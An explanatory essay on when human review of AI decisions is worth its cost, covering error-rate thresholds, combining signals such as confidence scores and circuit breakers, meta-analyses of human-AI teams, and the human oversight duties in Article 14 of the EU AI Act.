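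A bank can lower the threshold by making wrong overrides rarer. Suppose a second person must confirm each override, and approves 90% of justified overrides and 10% of unjustified ones. Together, the two reviewers correct 63% of errors and wrongly overturn 0.3% of correct decisions, so the threshold falls from 4.1% to about 0.5%. The consensus conference in German breast screening works this way, although it takes more people's time.

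The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. If a missed error costs M and a spoiled decision costs S, review pays when:

p > (r + wS) / (cM + wS)

High stakes can now bring the threshold close to zero, but only if they are high on one side. With M at 100,000 euros and S at 1,000, the threshold is 0.06%, or about one case in 1,750. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes the same point about classification, that even with a perfect reviewer, the right threshold depends on what the AI predicted, because a missed problem and a false alarm have different costs.

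That paper also covers reviewers who have time for only some of the cases that warrant review. They should take the ones with the largest expected saving, which are not always the ones most likely to be wrong. Reviewing a decision that has a 14% chance of error and would lose 1,000 euros if wrong saves about 62 euros on average. Reviewing one that has a 7% chance of error and would lose 10,000 euros saves about 201 euros, so it should come first, but a queue sorted by confidence score alone would put it second.

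Besides wages, the cost r includes the delay that each review causes for everything behind it in the queue (*Queue & AI*, 2026). If this delay raised r from 10 euros to 40, the alert reviewer's threshold at a loss of 1,000 euros would rise from 5.5% to 9.6%. Review can also be the largest running cost of an AI system. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology officer at a software company cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable cost of a bank's customer-service agent. He has a commercial interest, and the figure covers only one type of agent.

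People may not apply an error-rate threshold by themselves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer would. The AI was told that a full check of a financial draft took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking everything saved time overall once the error rate was above 4.5%. The AI checked more as the stated error rate rose, but it did not follow the threshold exactly. The experiment had no human reviewers.

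### Four decisions

The same technology officer suggests matching review to customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. These criteria are sensible, but they omit the volume of decisions and the time available for review, which rule out some signals.

| | Product recommendation | Benefits refusal | Cancer reading | Agent deleting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Small | Large | Very large if it misses a cancer | Anything from trivial to very large |
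| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Low for a missed cancer | Full with a backup, none without |
| Time available | Under a second | Days or weeks | Days | Under a second, unless the system waits |
| Volume | Millions | Thousands | Hundreds of thousands | Hundreds of actions in a session |
| Main signal | Departure from the usual pattern | Structured rationale | Risk score, then an alert on disagreement | Circuit breaker |
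| If nobody responds | It goes out | The refusal waits | The result waits | The deletion waits |

When an online shop recommends hiking boots to someone who wanted running shoes, the mistake costs the shop perhaps a euro, so no confidence score could justify a 10-euro review. The shop should instead watch overall figures, such as the share of recommended products that customers return. If that share doubles, a circuit breaker could replace the recommendations with a list of best-sellers, which keeps the shop open while someone investigates.

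Some recommendations can hurt people, such as when a pharmacy's website suggests a medicine that interacts with one already in the basket. Nobody can check these recommendations one at a time either, but a pharmacist can check the pair of medicines once for every customer who might buy them together.

Someone wrongly refused benefits can lose their home, and paying them months later doesn't undo an eviction. The office has days to decide, so it can hold every refusal until an officer has checked it. A form that shows the amount, the page and the rule makes these checks practical. The office can also use confidence scores to order the queue, and a breaker to stop refusals (but not approvals) if the number of refusals suddenly jumps.

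In the invented benefits office, 8% of the AI's refusals were wrong. Suppose a wrong refusal does 5,000 euros' worth of harm, a wrong payment costs 1,000 euros, and a review costs 10 euros. With the alert reviewer's rates, checking every refusal is worth the cost if more than 1.1% of refusals are wrong, and the office's 8% is well above that.

AI flags alone would be a poor substitute for ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits in which an AI flags payments that may be wrong. It counted how many jurisdictions would reach a target for payment errors if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and how many would if staff also did ordinary reviews.

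| Share of detectable errors the AI flags | Flagged cases only | Combined with ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 jurisdictions | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

In a simulation with assumed rates, ordinary review with a mediocre AI did better than a perfect flag without ordinary review, because staff also found errors in unflagged cases. The simulation covered payment amounts, not refusals.

**A cancer reading.** Errors are rare here, and one kind is much worse than the other. With invented costs of 100,000 euros for M and 1,000 for S, the threshold would be 0.06%, which falls between the cancer rates in two of the Swedish trial's groups. Screening found cancer in 0.02% of women with scores of 1 to 7 and 0.47% of those with scores of 8 or 9. A programme using these costs would have people read the higher-scoring group but not the lower. That conclusion is fragile, because if a missed cancer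 counted four times as much, the threshold would fall below 0.02% and a person should read them all.

A risk score is suited to deciding how many people read an image, and a disagreement alert is suited to use after a radiologist has cleared it. A programme also needs to watch its recall rate, because neither signal would reveal a problem like London's, where too many scores were above the threshold.

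**An agent can delete data** in less than a second, too fast for a reviewer to step in, and asking for approval every time teaches people to approve by habit. The system should let reversible actions through and hold the few that nobody can undo. It can often avoid the need for approval by making a backup first, which makes the deletion reversible. If the agent keeps trying, a breaker should stop the whole run.

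Many organisations instead limit how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. An organisation therefore can't work out from accuracy alone how many reviewers it will need. Such a gap may arise because some systems' signals identify their errors better than others' do.

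### Which signals to combine

A second signal helps most when it draws on different evidence from the first. Suppose the bank in our invented example adds another signal that also flags 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, and the two signals' errors are independent.

| Flags on a decision | Decisions | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 226 | 128 | 57% |
| One | 1,828 | 64 | 3.5% |
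| Neither | 7,946 | 8 | 0.1% |

Reviewing all 2,054 files that either signal flags would catch 192 of the 200 errors. But most of those files have only one flag, and their decisions have a 3.5% chance of being wrong. That is below the alert reviewer's floor of 4.1%, so she would spoil more of those decisions than she fixed.

The bank does better by sending the reviewer only the 226 files with both flags. She fixes about 90 errors and wrongly overturns about 3 correct decisions, for a net gain of 87. With a single signal, she reads 1,140 files, fixes 112 errors and overturns 29 correct decisions, for a net gain of 83. If missing an error were much worse than overturning a correct decision, the files with one flag would be worth reading too.

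A second signal adds little if it comes from the same source as the first. A confidence score, a written rationale and repeated runs of the same language model all come from that model. If the model gets a rule wrong, it may still produce a high confidence score, a persuasive rationale and the same answer ten times. Together, these three signals would give the bank little more evidence than one.

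Different models are less likely to miss the same errors, though they can still all miss the same one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, so the study does not show how many the combined systems would raise.

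The structured form in the housing example is also poor at revealing omissions, so an office that combines it with pooled AI checks is checking for the same problems twice. To find omissions, the office needs someone to read the original file, at least for a random sample of cases, or ask the applicant.

Random samples complement every other signal because they don't depend on the AI's view of the case. However, the EDPS notes that a sample usually reveals an error after the decision has taken effect, and that it doesn't help people whose cases it leaves out. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low, and checking that the sample covers different groups of people.

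Alerts also compete for attention. A hospital that adds a second sepsis alert may get fewer responses to the first, even if the two models are independent. A circuit breaker needs no attention until it trips, so it combines well with almost any other signal. But like any monitor that relies on a baseline, it misses errors that were there from the start.

### Does a reviewer make decisions more accurate?

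Organisations often assume that a person and an AI will do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of −0.5 means the first group did half a standard deviation worse than the second.

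| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis (95% confidence interval) | 2026 analysis (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The person or the AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI improved people's work, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. For a bank that already has an AI system and is deciding whether to add a reviewer, the relevant experiments are those in which the AI was better than the person. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 in those experiments, but beat both by 0.46 when the person was better.

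One set of experiments covered in the 2024 analysis used the same design for two tasks, and people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one and more accurate on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

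The average loss does not appear in every set of studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis found a loss again in newer work, but only 171 of its results included the AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. In both analyses, results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

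Neither analysis directly tested override signals. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Showing confidence scores or explanations made no significant difference in that analysis. This is evidence against showing a score to a reviewer who decides every case, but not against using the score to choose which cases the reviewer sees. The review rule predicts a loss when a weaker reviewer checks everything, but can predict a gain when the same reviewer sees only the cases most likely to be wrong.

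In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support to dividing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

In the newer analysis, people also improved more on their solo performance when the AI explained itself. This fits the tutoring experiment, in which written reasons led people to agree more often with an AI that was usually right.

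*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court cases in which one side wins because the other never responded. People checked whether each case met the legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant that cited the documents. Over 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved time. This result supports giving reviewers reasons that point to a specific page, but the study compared assisted people with unassisted ones, so it does not show whether a person improves on the AI.

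Another experiment gives more reason to doubt that reviewers will stop the worst mistakes. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises a study by Sele and Chugunova, in which 292 students predicted other people's results in a maths test. The students could adjust a recommended estimate, but their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They adjusted recommendations with large errors less often, and by less, than those with small errors. They had only a short profile to go on, so a reviewer with a full file should do better.

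### Reasons to review below the threshold

An organisation may have good reasons to review decisions that the rule doesn't select for review. The rule counts only outcomes, but a person who loses her housing support also has a claim to an explanation and to someone who will answer for the decision, including in court, where a confidence score can't be questioned. The Business Times article accepts that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, as long as the bank can say which risk the checkpoint controls.

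Suppose the benefits office gets a better AI, and only 0.5% of its refusals are wrong. That is below the 1.1% threshold, so checking every refusal would cost more than it saved. The office could still decide that no one should lose support unless a person has considered their case. It should then acknowledge the extra cost and limit it by having a second officer confirm overrides.

It could also make the review more useful by asking the applicant for her side before the refusal takes effect. She knows things the file doesn't contain, such as why 3,000 euros arrived last week. An officer who hears from her will catch more errors than one who rereads the papers the AI has already processed.

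The office also has a practical reason to keep reviewing refusals. It needed reviews to find that 0.5% of refusals are wrong, and without them it would not notice the rate rising to 5%.

Volume can also turn a small error rate into a large harm. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI tools triple the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. The agency may need more review, but its staff can read only so many files, so it might have to limit the number of applications it takes in.

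### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will make human oversight compulsory for many systems, regardless of the result of such a calculation. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit assessment and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

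The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state"

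Under the last item's wording, a plain off switch might not be enough for a system that can cause harm by stopping, such as a program halfway through moving a database.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

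The word "separately" matters because it affects how many errors get through. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%. If the second person sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 10%. The EDPS distinguishes these two forms of the "four-eyes principle" and notes that the first judgement has less influence when the two people judge in parallel, without knowing each other's answer.

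In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier see two problems with the duty on automation bias. First, the provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and management also shape it. The Act separately requires that organisation to assign competent people. Second, the duty is hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer deferred too much requires knowing the right decision. Planting errors would provide that knowledge, at least for the test cases.

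*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) found that the Act gives companies limited guidance on how to meet these duties, especially companies that build a hiring system on someone else's language model and can't see how the model works. The paper provides a checklist of questions to fill the gap.

Companies have more time than lawmakers first planned. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex and in force since 27 July 2026, sets these dates:

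| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already fall under EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the fields the first date covers, which would include the benefits refusal. Medical devices come under the later date, according to the National Law Review, so the cancer reading would be covered from 2028. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary product recommendation would normally not count as high-risk, and a coding agent's status depends on what it is used for.

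### Assumptions that a legal duty can't secure

The EDPS's 2025 analysis is useful to read alongside Article 14 because it describes organisations that harmed people despite having some form of human oversight.

| Assumption the EDPS rejects | Its example | Closest requirement in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers have real authority | England's exam regulator used an algorithm that lowered about 40% of grades in 2020. Its advisory group had no power to change how it was applied. | Power to override or reverse an output |
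| Overseers want to correct errors | Staff of Australia's Robodebt scheme could stop wrong debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume. | None on targets or incentives |
| Overseers can take over at any moment | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018. | Ability to monitor and stop the system |
| Explanations help people catch errors | Clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when wrong advice came with simple explanations. | Ability to interpret the output |
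| Oversight makes up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge them. | Oversight deals in particular with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements |

Robodebt is the clearest example of how an organisation could formally satisfy a duty and gain nothing from it. The scheme ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. Staff had the authority and understanding to override a debt notice, but many processed the notices without properly reviewing them. In terms of the review rule, their catch rate was close to zero, so no threshold would have made their review worthwhile.

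The EDPS asks for standards and measures that show whether oversight finds and corrects errors. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how to test for it. Measuring catch and spoil rates on planted cases would be a reasonable start, though this would not have revealed the effect of Robodebt's targets unless staff had worked under them during the test.

On the last assumption, the EDPS and the AI Act largely agree that a reviewer can't be the main remedy for a bad system. The EDPS wants organisations to reject some systems outright, such as those that claim to recognise job applicants' emotions. If such a system has no sound basis for its scores, a recruiter can't correct them, and the only useful override is to stop using the system.
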